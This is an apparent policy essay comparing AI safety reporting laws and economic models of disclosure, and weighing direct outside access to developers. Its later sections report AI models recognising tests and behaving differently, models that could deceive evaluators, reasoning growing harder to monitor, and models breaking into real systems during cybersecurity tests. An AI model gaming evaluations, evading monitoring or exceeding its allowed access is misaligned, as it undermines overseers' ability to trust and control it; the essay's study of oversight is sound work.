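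California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

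The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) divides the safety duties for the most capable models into ten commitments. These include deciding whether to continue developing a model, as well as whether to release it. The table lists the main reporting duties in California and under the code.

| Duty | When | To whom | Public or confidential | Penalty or enforcement | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
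| SB 53: summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule set by the developer | Cal OES | Confidential | Up to $1 million per violation | Interim checkpoint |
| SB 53: transparency report, including summaries of risk assessments and their results | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model | Everyone, through the developer's website | Public, with redactions allowed | Up to $1 million per violation | Release duty |
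| SB 53: report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Cal OES, or for the 24-hour report an appropriate authority such as the police | Exempt from public records law | Up to $1 million per violation | Incident duty |
| EU code: safety framework | Within four weeks of telling the Commission that a model meets the systemic-risk threshold, and at least two weeks before launch | AI Office | Full version to the office, public summary where necessary | Commission powers under the AI Act | Description of procedures |
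| EU code: lighter evaluations during development | At trigger points that the developer sets and justifies | No separate report due at each point | Inside the company at first | Commission powers under the AI Act | Interim test without an interim report |
| EU code: model report | Before the model goes on the market, with later updates | AI Office | Full version to the office, public summary where necessary | Commission powers under the AI Act | Release duty |
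| EU code: report of a serious incident | Without undue delay, for example within two days if it affects critical infrastructure | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | No general duty to publish | Commission powers under the AI Act | Incident duty |

Europe's maximum penalties are larger than California's. For a company at California's $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue, and it is a far smaller share for the largest developers. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to demand information, obtain access to a model or order a recall. The AI Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

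New York and Illinois have passed laws that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe as inspired by SB 53. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), an article on the trade news site The Paypers, reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation.

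Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

### Which duties are checkpoints

Of the duties in the table, only California's internal-use summary requires a developer to report on its risk assessments at intervals, even if no release is planned and nothing has gone wrong. It covers a period that the other California reports miss. The release report is due only when a developer makes a model available to outsiders, and sharing it with outside testers doesn't count. A company that kept its best model for its own use only would never have to produce a release report on it, but would still have to summarize any assessments of the risks from using it.

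The EU code comes close to creating a checkpoint, but it doesn't require developers to report when they run tests during development. The AI Office knows each signatory's trigger points, so it could narrow this gap by using its new powers to ask for results soon after one has passed. Whether it does so depends on its staff and priorities, whereas a standing duty would require developers to report without being asked.

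Illinois audits will follow a regular yearly schedule, but a company could train, use and release a model between two audits. New York's 72-hour rule, like California's incident rule, requires companies to report incidents, so it is not a checkpoint either. All these systems use published frameworks, from which officials can learn how a company intends to handle a bad result but not whether it has had one.

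### Proposals to go further

California's government has recommended much closer oversight of AI development. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced on November 18 that companies should undergo independent safety testing and verification at all stages of training, development and deployment. The state would set the baseline standards, and it could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit AI systems that design their own successors. Most of these recommendations would need new legislation.

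Governor Gavin Newsom has already laid part of the groundwork by signing SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations to verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. If the Legislature adopted the November recommendations, developers would face tests at the stages of a project in addition to deadlines for summaries. These tests would be the closest equivalent in American law to the milestone in the economic models, although outsiders would do much of the checking.

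The Assure Act, a California bill for the coming session, takes a similar approach. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reported on December 7 that the bill would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models.

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law by early December 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

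- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which makes it a checkpoint at release.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

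Britain has no law of this kind yet. The Commons committee wants one that would close the ten gaps it identified, along with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, but the prime minister has so far offered principles rather than a bill.

### Where a mandate would add most

Supporters of these laws usually cite fairness between companies and the speed of the technology. Another argument is an inference from Senkov's deadline model, which is about startups and investors, not AI. In that model, only agents who struggle to attract funding volunteer bad news early, so an outside rule should change disclosure more for a developer with eager investors and customers.

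The two-year example from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much more a mandated checkpoint could reveal. Suppose an outside authority sets the date that suits the funder best. The chance that the funder learns of an unfinished first stage then rises from zero to 29% for the project with a cost-benefit ratio of 0.35, and from zero to about 20% for the more promising project, with a ratio of 0.25. The gain is largest just below the cut-off of 0.407, where the agent can only just win funding without offering to disclose bad news. There the same formula sets the checkpoint at about 0.84 years, with a 43% chance of revealing an unfinished first stage that the agent would not have disclosed voluntarily.

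Above the cut-off, the agent starts to offer a date of its own, so the mandate adds less. At a ratio of 0.43, the mandate raises the chance of bad news by 29 percentage points, from 26% to 55%. A mandate therefore adds most for projects good enough to attract money without candor, but not so good that an unfinished first stage would hardly matter to the funder.

This gives some support to SB 53's revenue threshold. Lawmakers limited the heaviest duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue to spare smaller ones the burden, but those large companies are also the least likely to need to win over an investor by promising to report bad news early. If the model is a fair guide, the law applies its only true checkpoint to the developers least inclined to create one themselves.

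## The case against compelling disclosure

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, buyers infer bad news from a seller's silence. If those conditions held for AI developers, a reporting law would be unnecessary, even for developers who had not promised to disclose bad news early. Other critics think such a law could do harm by discouraging developers from testing, alerting rivals to a breakthrough, or leading companies to keep their models out of the countries that adopt it. These objections are independent of one another, and a well-designed rule can avoid some of them.

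### Would silence give a developer away?

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist selling boxes that hold up to 100 apples each. Buyers know that the seller knows the exact number in each box. The seller may say as little as it likes but may not lie. If it says that a box holds "at least six" apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven the seller would have said seven and charged more. If it says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. Buyers assume the worst consistent with what they have heard, so the seller does best by telling them everything.

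The same reasoning applies to test results. Suppose a model is equally likely to be low, moderate or high risk, and customers who knew its risk would pay 100 for a low-risk model, 50 for a moderate-risk one and 30 for a high-risk one. If every developer stayed silent, customers would pay the average, which is 60. Developers with low-risk models would then publish their results to get 100. Customers would offer the remaining silent developers only 40, the average for moderate- and high-risk models, so those with moderate-risk models would publish too and get 50. This unraveling would leave only developers with high-risk models silent, and everyone would know that their models were high risk.

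Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studies what he calls games of persuasion, in which an interested party chooses what evidence to show a decision-maker. In one example, a regulated firm can conceal data from its regulator but cannot falsify it. If communication is free and the regulator can detect any withholding, the regulator should respond with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything missing is very unfavorable. The firm then does best to disclose everything.

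Grossman assumes that sellers cannot lie, either because the law forbids it or because they guarantee their statements, and asks what a duty to disclose would add. On this view, a government should still punish false safety claims but rely on skeptical customers and officials to prompt disclosure.

Unraveling doesn't occur in Senkov's deadline model, where an agent with a promising project says nothing about the first stage and still gets funding. The agent commits to silence before learning anything, so the funder can't infer anything from its later silence. A developer that decides what to report after seeing its scores is in the same position as Grossman's seller, whose silence buyers take as a sign of low quality.

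Unlike Grossman's buyers, who know that the seller has counted the apples, outsiders often don't know whether a developer has run a particular test. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) uses this kind of uncertainty to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings.

Suppose half of the developers in the example never ran the test. Customers would pay 60 for a model they knew was untested. If every developer with a moderate- or high-risk result keeps quiet, 60% of the silent developers never ran the test and 40% are withholding a result. Customers will pay 52 for a model from this mixed group. A developer with a moderate-risk model would get only 50 by publishing, so unraveling stops after the first step. A developer with a high-risk model also gets 52, though customers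 would value that model at 30 if they knew its score.

In this way, firms that hide their results can "ride on the coattails" of firms that don't know their own risk, as Polinsky and Shavell (2010) write in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. Customers offer developers that haven't tested 52 instead of 60. Hiding becomes harder as testing becomes more common. If nine in ten developers had run the test, those with moderate-risk models would publish, and customers would pay a silent developer only 37.5.

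Developers can also stay silent because disclosure is costly, as Robert Verrecchia pointed out in 1983. Suppose that every developer has tested its model, but publishing the results costs 30 in legal review and in secrets lost to rivals. A developer with a low-risk model still publishes, because it would have 70 left after that cost, more than it could earn by staying silent. A developer with a moderate-risk model would have only 20 left, so it stays silent, which would earn it 30 even if customers assumed the worst. Customers therefore can't distinguish moderate-risk from high-risk models, and pay 40 for either.

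Laboratory evidence also casts doubt on unraveling. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested it with a simple game in which one player could disclose information to another. According to the abstract reproduced in Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is*, senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to their beliefs about the receivers, and a sender who expects receivers to be trusting has little reason to disclose unfavorable information. The failure of unraveling is also one of the main questions in Dranove and Jin's (2010) *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, which reviews evidence on disclosure from health care, education and finance.

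Catastrophic risk weakens the argument further. Grossman's buyers care about the number of apples because they are paying for them. A company that buys an AI model to write software loses little if a stranger can use the same model to make a pathogen, so it has little reason to pay less when the developer publishes no biology score. An oversight body cares about the pathogen, but its skepticism does the developer no harm unless the body can delay a release, order more tests or impose some other consequence.

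Opponents of compulsion could propose a lighter rule that requires developers to disclose which tests they ran, but not the results. Outsiders could then treat every missing score as a bad one. The rule would still need a government to enforce it. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor cannot certify that a firm lacks information, because the auditor can't discover what the firm knows. A state has a better chance of finding out because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath.

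### Choosing not to look

A duty to disclose results applies only to results that exist, so a developer can also comply by testing less. A developer may do this even when testing is free. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, working paper 1984, journal version 1985) examines that case.

Suppose that, in the earlier example with prices of 100, 50 and 30, any developer can test for free and disclosure is voluntary. Customers assume that a silent developer has tested its model and is hiding the worst result, so they offer it 30. A developer that tests gets 100, 50 or 30 with equal probability, an average of 60, so testing is worthwhile.

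Compulsory disclosure removes the pressure to test if customers expect developers to obey the law. Customers then take silence to mean that the developer hasn't tested, not that it is hiding a bad result, so they offer the average price of 60. Testing also brings in 60 on average, so the developer no longer gains from it, and a small cost or a dislike of risk is enough to deter it.

Polinsky and Shavell study the more realistic case in which testing costs money and some firms can test more cheaply than others. With simple numbers, their formulas give a firm a profit of 16 if customers know its product is safer than average, 4 if they know it is more dangerous, and 9 if they know nobody has tested it. The good and bad results are equally likely. When disclosure is compulsory, a firm that tests therefore earns 10 on average before the cost of testing, only 1 more than a firm that doesn't test.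 Suppose a third of firms can test for 0.5, a third for 3, and the rest would find testing far too expensive. Only the first third will test.

When disclosure is voluntary, the firms that can test for 3 also test. A firm with a good result still earns 16, while one with a bad result stays silent, as do the firms that didn't test. Half of the silent firms are now hiding a bad result, so customers are warier and each silent firm earns 6.25. A firm that tests earns about 11.1 on average before the cost of testing, about 4.9 more than one that doesn't.

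Without a duty to disclose, the share of firms that test therefore doubles from one third to two thirds. Customers receive good news from a third of all firms instead of a sixth. However, they hear none of the bad results, which a sixth of firms would have had to publish under a duty to disclose.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure is better when the additional good news is worth more than the hidden bad news and the cost of the extra tests combined. This is a weak argument against AI checkpoints because their main purpose is to reveal bad news, and an oversight body gains little from learning that more models are harmless if it never learns which ones are dangerous.

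The objection is stronger if developers act on what they find. A developer might test Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, find that it could help a novice make a pathogen, and quietly add safeguards. A developer that skipped the test for fear of having to report the result would not know to add them. Polinsky and Shavell's analysis leaves out this benefit of testing because it assumes that firms cannot make a product safer after testing it.

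Their result changes if firms must compensate customers for all harm regardless of fault, because customers then stop caring about risk and the two disclosure rules become equivalent. This equivalence offers little reassurance about a catastrophe, where the victims may not be customers and the damages may exceed what the developer can pay.

Some economists think voluntary disclosure leads to too much testing. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, finds that a duty to disclose is socially desirable for sellers. An account of a Harvard Law School workshop illustrates the reasoning with an owner deciding whether to hire a surveyor. If the owner must reveal the findings, the survey is worth buying only if it is expected to add more to the asset's value than it costs. If the owner can keep bad news secret, a survey becomes too attractive, because a good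 result raises the price and the owner can ignore a bad one.

That conclusion assumes that the owner starts out knowing no more than the buyer. Bar-Gill and Porat, in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (2020), show that when the owner is better informed from the start, compulsory disclosure no longer gives the ideal result, and voluntary disclosure can be more efficient. AI developers probably are better informed, since engineers who have worked with Heron for weeks may well suspect what a formal biology evaluation would find. But if the developers that expect bad results are the ones that skip tests, outsiders should also treat a missing test as a bad sign, which would restore some of the pressure to test.

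Friehe and Schulte (2026) compare how compulsory and voluntary disclosure affect testing, and consider the roles of observability, liability and correlation between the risks of different products. If outsiders can see that a firm has tested, they will be suspicious if it then says nothing, so a duty to disclose may change little. AI models built in similar ways may share dangers, and a bad result for one model may then alarm the customers of another. Polinsky and Shavell avoid this complication by assuming that every firm makes a different product.

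Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could perfectly control what firms investigate, it should also make them disclose what they find. But regulators can't get that control by requiring tests as well as disclosure, because they don't know enough to specify every useful test. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and do not require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test fire resistance against a flame of a set intensity for 30 minutes, but they need not test for longer or measure how poisonous the smoke is.

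A list of AI tests would probably have larger gaps, since a new model may have dangerous abilities that nobody thought to include. California and the EU code avoid a rigid list by leaving much of the choice of tests to developers. But DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. An AI developer could likewise report only that a model fell below its danger threshold, not how close it came. In the paper's model, a higher certification standard can improve the information buyers receive, which suggests that an oversight body should at least set the threshold.

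Larger fines can't be relied on to replace a good list of required disclosures. Dye's *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (2017) considers a seller who can avoid liability either by disclosing any information they receive or by not acquiring any. It finds that higher penalties or better detection can reduce disclosure.

Developers have their own reasons to test, since the scores help them judge a model's general ability before they sell it. A duty to disclose is therefore most likely to discourage tests with little commercial use, such as a month spent trying to get Heron to help with a pathogen. An oversight body would most want developers to run these tests, so a duty to test should focus on them.

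### A warning that speeds up a rival

A truthful report can also do harm if a rival reads it. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a developer that has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. If the developer publishes a warning, defenders can protect themselves, for instance by patching vulnerable software. But dangerous capabilities appear more often in advanced models, so a rival that sees the warning may infer that the developer is ahead and start its own next training run sooner, which Ding calls pursuit.

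Ding's motivating example is Anthropic's April 2026 warning about the hacking ability of its unreleased Mythos model. Shortly afterward, OpenAI expanded its program for giving trusted users access to cybersecurity tools. Ding acknowledges that public records can't establish whether the warning affected OpenAI's release schedule. Another episode gives clearer evidence that developers react to news of others' progress. OpenAI reported that it began targeted work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere.

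In the model, the developer knows how advanced it is, but the rival doesn't. The result depends on the following quantities:

- K is the developer's loss from pursuit. It is 2 for an advanced developer (K_H) and 1 for a less advanced one (K_L), because an advanced developer has a more valuable lead to lose.
- q is the share of dangerous findings that come from advanced developers, here 0.6.
- u is how confident the rival must be that the developer is advanced before pursuit is worthwhile, here 0.5.
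- b is the developer's benefit from reporting, here 2. It includes the lower risk of an accident that would also harm the developer.
- C is the highest possible cost of preparing a report, here 5. Actual costs are spread evenly between zero and C.

If the rival pursues with probability x, a developer reports a dangerous finding when its benefit b exceeds its reporting cost plus Kx, its expected loss from the rival's pursuit. It therefore reports a share (b − Kx)/C of its dangerous findings.

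If the rival never reacted to warnings, both kinds of developer would report 40% of their findings. Advanced developers would then issue 60% of the warnings, which is enough to make pursuit worthwhile. If the rival always reacted, an advanced developer would lose 2 from pursuit, which would cancel the whole benefit of reporting, so it would stay silent. Only less advanced developers would issue warnings, and the rival would have no reason to pursue them. The outcome therefore settles between these extremes, at

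x = b/b†, where b† = K_H + (1−q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u).

With these numbers, b† is 4, so half the warnings trigger pursuit. Advanced developers report 20% of their dangerous findings and the others report 30%, or 24% overall. Exactly half the warnings come from advanced developers, so the rival is indifferent between pursuing and keeping to its planned pace.

If a law requires developers to publish every dangerous finding, advanced developers can no longer opt out, so 60% of the warnings come from them and the rival always pursues. The share of dangerous findings that lead to pursuit rises from 12% to 100%.

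Whether this makes the world more dangerous depends on how much protection the extra warnings provide. Ding assumes, for illustration, that a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and pursuit raises it by 4. With these values, in the example above, voluntary warnings reduce the average accident risk by 0.24 points per dangerous finding, while compulsory publication raises it by 1 point. Compulsory publication would reduce risk if a warning lowered the chance of an accident by more than 4 points. Nobody has measured these effects for AI. The argument also assumes that the rival could catch up, because news of an insurmountable lead would discourage pursuit.

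A duty to publish that carries only modest penalties could also backfire. A fine for silence has the same effect as a higher b, because the developer's decision depends on how much better off it is reporting than staying silent. When b rises from 2 to 2.8, the share of findings that developers report rises from 24% to about 34%, and the chance that a warning triggers pursuit rises from 50% to 70%. Half of the warnings still come from advanced developers, so Ding cautions that someone tracking only the number and technical content of the warnings would miss the faster race.

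The danger comes from publishing the report. A developer could report to an oversight body in confidence, and its rival would learn nothing unless the report leaked. The table applies Ding's model to the same example. In the row where developers can choose a channel, confidential reporting has a benefit of 1.8 instead of 2 because it reaches fewer defenders.

| Reporting rule | Dangerous findings reported | Public warnings that trigger pursuit | Dangerous findings that trigger pursuit |
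|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, public only | 24% | 50% | 12% |
| Compulsory publication | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Voluntary, confidential only | 40% | No public warnings | 0% |
| Voluntary, choice of public or confidential | 37% | 10% | 3% |
| Compulsory, confidential only | 100% | No public warnings | 0% |

Ding does not analyze compulsory confidential reporting, but the result follows from the model's assumption that a rival with no news keeps to its planned pace. A voluntary confidential channel removes the fear of pursuit, but developers still withhold 60% of their findings because of the cost of reporting, so a mandate would still increase disclosure.

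When developers can choose between public and confidential reporting, the less advanced ones all report publicly, while the advanced ones send about 30% of their reports confidentially. The rival then pursues only one public warning in ten. If it pursued more often, advanced developers would all report confidentially, and the rival would be pursuing developers with nothing worth copying. In Ding's own example, which uses different numbers, adding the confidential channel reduces the chance of pursuit after a public warning from 61% to 8% and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large.

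Confidentiality can reduce protection, because a software company can't fix a flaw that only a state office knows about. Ding finds that public warnings alone are safer than confidential ones alone when their extra protection outweighs the pursuit they provoke. In Ding's model, confidential reports go straight to defenders, but an oversight body would have to decide whom to tell, and anyone it told could leak the warning. Ding also suggests that an oversight body could keep confidential records of compulsory evaluations, which would show how selective the public warnings were.

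Ding's argument is strong against a law that would require developers to publish alarming results from unreleased models. It is much weaker against California's internal-use summaries, which are confidential. Even the public report due at release may give a rival little information that it couldn't get by using the model.

### Models kept out of a strict market

A developer that dislikes a country's reporting rules can also release its models only in other countries. The country would then lose access to the models and might learn less about them than it would have without the rules.

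GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* has the best data on how often companies hold models back. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

The most capable models rarely reached the UK or the EU late. The UK had no delay for any model that ranked first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The EU had a 71-day delay for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the top model, although software developers there could build on it as soon as those in the US could.

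GovAI used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each of the 68 delays and non-releases, and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data. Models that handled images, audio or live video seemed to face greater barriers than text models. Nine cases had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, limited language support or a product that wasn't ready.

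Regulation can therefore keep models out of a market, but these delays came mostly from privacy law. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused any. That finding is only mildly reassuring, because the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data and became enforceable in August 2026, after the data ended. A company might ignore a rule that carries no penalty but hold back a model once it could be fined.

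Privacy rules can also require more of a company than reporting rules do. The company may have to change its training data or redesign a product, whereas it can write much of a safety report from evaluations it has already run. The UK's data protection law is broadly similar to the EU's, yet companies held back fewer models in the UK. GovAI thinks this is probably because the EU enforced its law more aggressively and was slower to clarify how it applied to language models. If that is right, an oversight body can reduce the risk of delays by stating early and precisely what a report must contain.

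Delays have generally become less common. GovAI found no case in the first five months of 2026 in which a company delayed the release of a public model in the EU or UK or withheld it there, though companies limited several powerful models to selected organizations. American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its widely available Fable model and the restricted version of Mythos. GovAI suggests that US national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

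How easily a developer can avoid a reporting duty depends on what triggers it. A developer can avoid the EU code's model report by staying out of the European market, although someone elsewhere could still use the model to attack Europeans' computer systems. Refusing to sell a model to Californians would not free a developer from the state's internal-use summaries. The developer might have to move its research out of the state, which would cost far more than postponing a launch.

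## The case for direct access instead of developers' reports

Some critics agree that governments should compel disclosure, but would rather have outsiders examine the models and records and question the staff than rely on a developer's own report. A law can set the deadline for a report, but the developer still picks the tests, sets the danger thresholds, decides how hard to push the model for its best performance, chooses when to stop testing, and writes the summary.

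### A truthful report that reveals little

Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, gives it 200 questions about laboratory work with pathogens. The developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards if Heron scores 60% or more. Heron answers 98 questions correctly, gets 42 wrong and refuses to answer the other 60. Its score is 49% if the developer counts refusals as wrong answers, but 70% if the developer leaves them out.

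| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Score | Position against the 60% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 98 out of 200 | 49% | Below |
| Leave them out | 98 out of 140 | 70% | Above |
| Count them as successes | 158 out of 200 | 79% | Above |

The developer counts the 60 refused questions as failures and reports on March 31 that Heron scored 49% on a 200-question biology test, below the company's threshold of 60%. The report is accurate, and the scoring rule is defensible because an ordinary user would get no help with the refused questions. But a criminal who found a way around the refusals, or a thief who stole the model and removed its safety training, might have a model that scores about 70%. An official who has only the summary cannot tell whether the model could score above the threshold without refusals.

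Stricter reporting rules would help somewhat. If the developer attached the five random samples that the EU code requires, there would be an 84% chance that at least one showed a refusal, which would give readers a reason to ask about the rest. But no sample could show how Heron would have done if experts had spent a month trying to get answers out of it, because nobody tried that. An earlier deadline would only have made the developer report the same 49% figure sooner.

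### Judgments that look like measurements

OpenAI made the opposite choice when it tested its GPT-6 Astra model. It counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have helped when it declined to, because it preferred to overestimate the model's abilities rather than miss a danger. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, finds this choice defensible but uses it to show how a value judgment can pass for a technical one. Nothing in the system card, OpenAI's published account of its tests, distinguishes the two.

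OpenAI reported in the same card that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor and that monitoring was less reliable. It released the model anyway, treating Astra's underlying alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as intended, as the main safeguard. Whether that risk was acceptable was a judgment that better measurements would not have settled. Some decisions have nothing to do with test methods, such as whether to give outside evaluators access. Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, then committed a few days later to letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

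Martino Lena traces the problem to the EU code, which names the stages at which developers must disclose information but lets them define what is relevant, so a developer can comply while disclosing little. Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's life cycle where developers make judgments about relevance. Developers would have to show where their own decisions fall on the list and explain the principles behind them, so the office could see which companies were consistent outliers.

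This argument supports better reports as much as direct access. All three examples come from public documents, so a careful reader can already spot some of these judgments. But developers leave others out, and Martino Lena regards access to the companies as a necessary first step toward making them answer for those.

### Trade secrets as a shield

A developer that leaves something out of a report can often give a respectable reason, such as protecting a trade secret. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) examines such reasons for systems that make decisions about people, such as loan applicants and job candidates. Companies say that rivals would copy a system if they could see how it worked, and that applicants would learn to game it. Either claim can be true, but a company can also make it to hide a biased or careless system, and outsiders can't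 easily tell the difference. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that companies should not have the final say over what stays secret.

Cofone and Strandburg propose starting with information that reveals no secrets, such as how often a system makes each kind of mistake and whom the mistakes affect. If the pattern looks suspicious, the company has to explain it, and the authorities can demand more information. They do not discuss safety evaluations, but a similar approach could work there. An oversight body could record how often a developer placed a model below a danger threshold and outside testers later disagreed. If nearly all of a company's mistakes made its models look safer, it would then have to justify its secrecy.

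Cofone and Strandburg also stress that disclosure comes in degrees. A company can show a regulator what it would not show a competitor. Protecting a trade secret is therefore a good reason not to publish a result, but it doesn't justify withholding the result from an oversight body that can keep it confidential.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method.

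Readers can't check most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of what the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers, which is the danger in Ding's model of rivals who react to warnings. That may well be right, but readers have to take it partly on trust. Unlike with a company's own summary, though, they know that someone outside the company has seen the evidence and could describe which redactions mattered to the conclusions.

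### Models that recognize a test

Even a developer that reports everything may have misleading results, because models increasingly notice when they are being tested. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse in ordinary use. Apollo Research (2026), an organization that tests whether models deceive their developers, warns that a model that can both deceive and recognize tests could appear harmless throughout an evaluation. Catching such a model later may also be getting harder. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening in the institute's pre-release tests.

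A developer's report may not distinguish between a model suspecting a test and acting differently because of it. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that awareness of a test had shaped the behavior of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model. It found them in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavior audit, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how the behavior changed. The model's good audit results overstate its safety if awareness made it more cautious, but understate it if awareness made it treat the stakes as unreal and take more risks.

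With direct access, outsiders could study the model's internal activity themselves or examine records of its ordinary work inside the company, where it had less reason to suspect a test. Neither method is foolproof, but both provide evidence that can't be obtained from a test score.

### What outsiders could find

The most familiar outsider is an evaluator who independently tests a finished model. The evaluator chooses the tests instead of the developer, and so could rerun Heron's biology questions on a version that doesn't refuse. Until recently, evaluators often received only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. It cites an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's autonomous systems. The problem arose much earlier in development, so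 testing the final version could not have caught it. Such a test also can't show whether the company's monitors cover all internal use or how staff respond to an alarm.

The public may also learn about an outside test mainly from the developer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes an arrangement in which evaluators could publish independently after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work. The company also wrote its own summary of the evaluators' key findings.

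An evaluator who reads a company's records can learn more than one who reads only its report. METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), it had only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), it also saw extensive private data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. An official who received only the overall verdict of low risk would not learn about the threshold.

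Evaluators can also work inside a company for weeks or months. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named four organizations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will stay four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a project lasting six weeks. The table lists the evaluators' tasks, including some from company announcements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

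| Organization | What it will examine at OpenAI | What this could add to OpenAI's own reports |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Evidence from training and internal use as well as from tests |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward | Failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed |
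| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | A view of how much a good score means |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Less for outsiders, since the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Outside access can also expose things that the company itself did not know. On July 30, 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January, so the July disclosure was incomplete, although it seems to have been candid. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts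 and found no others as serious.

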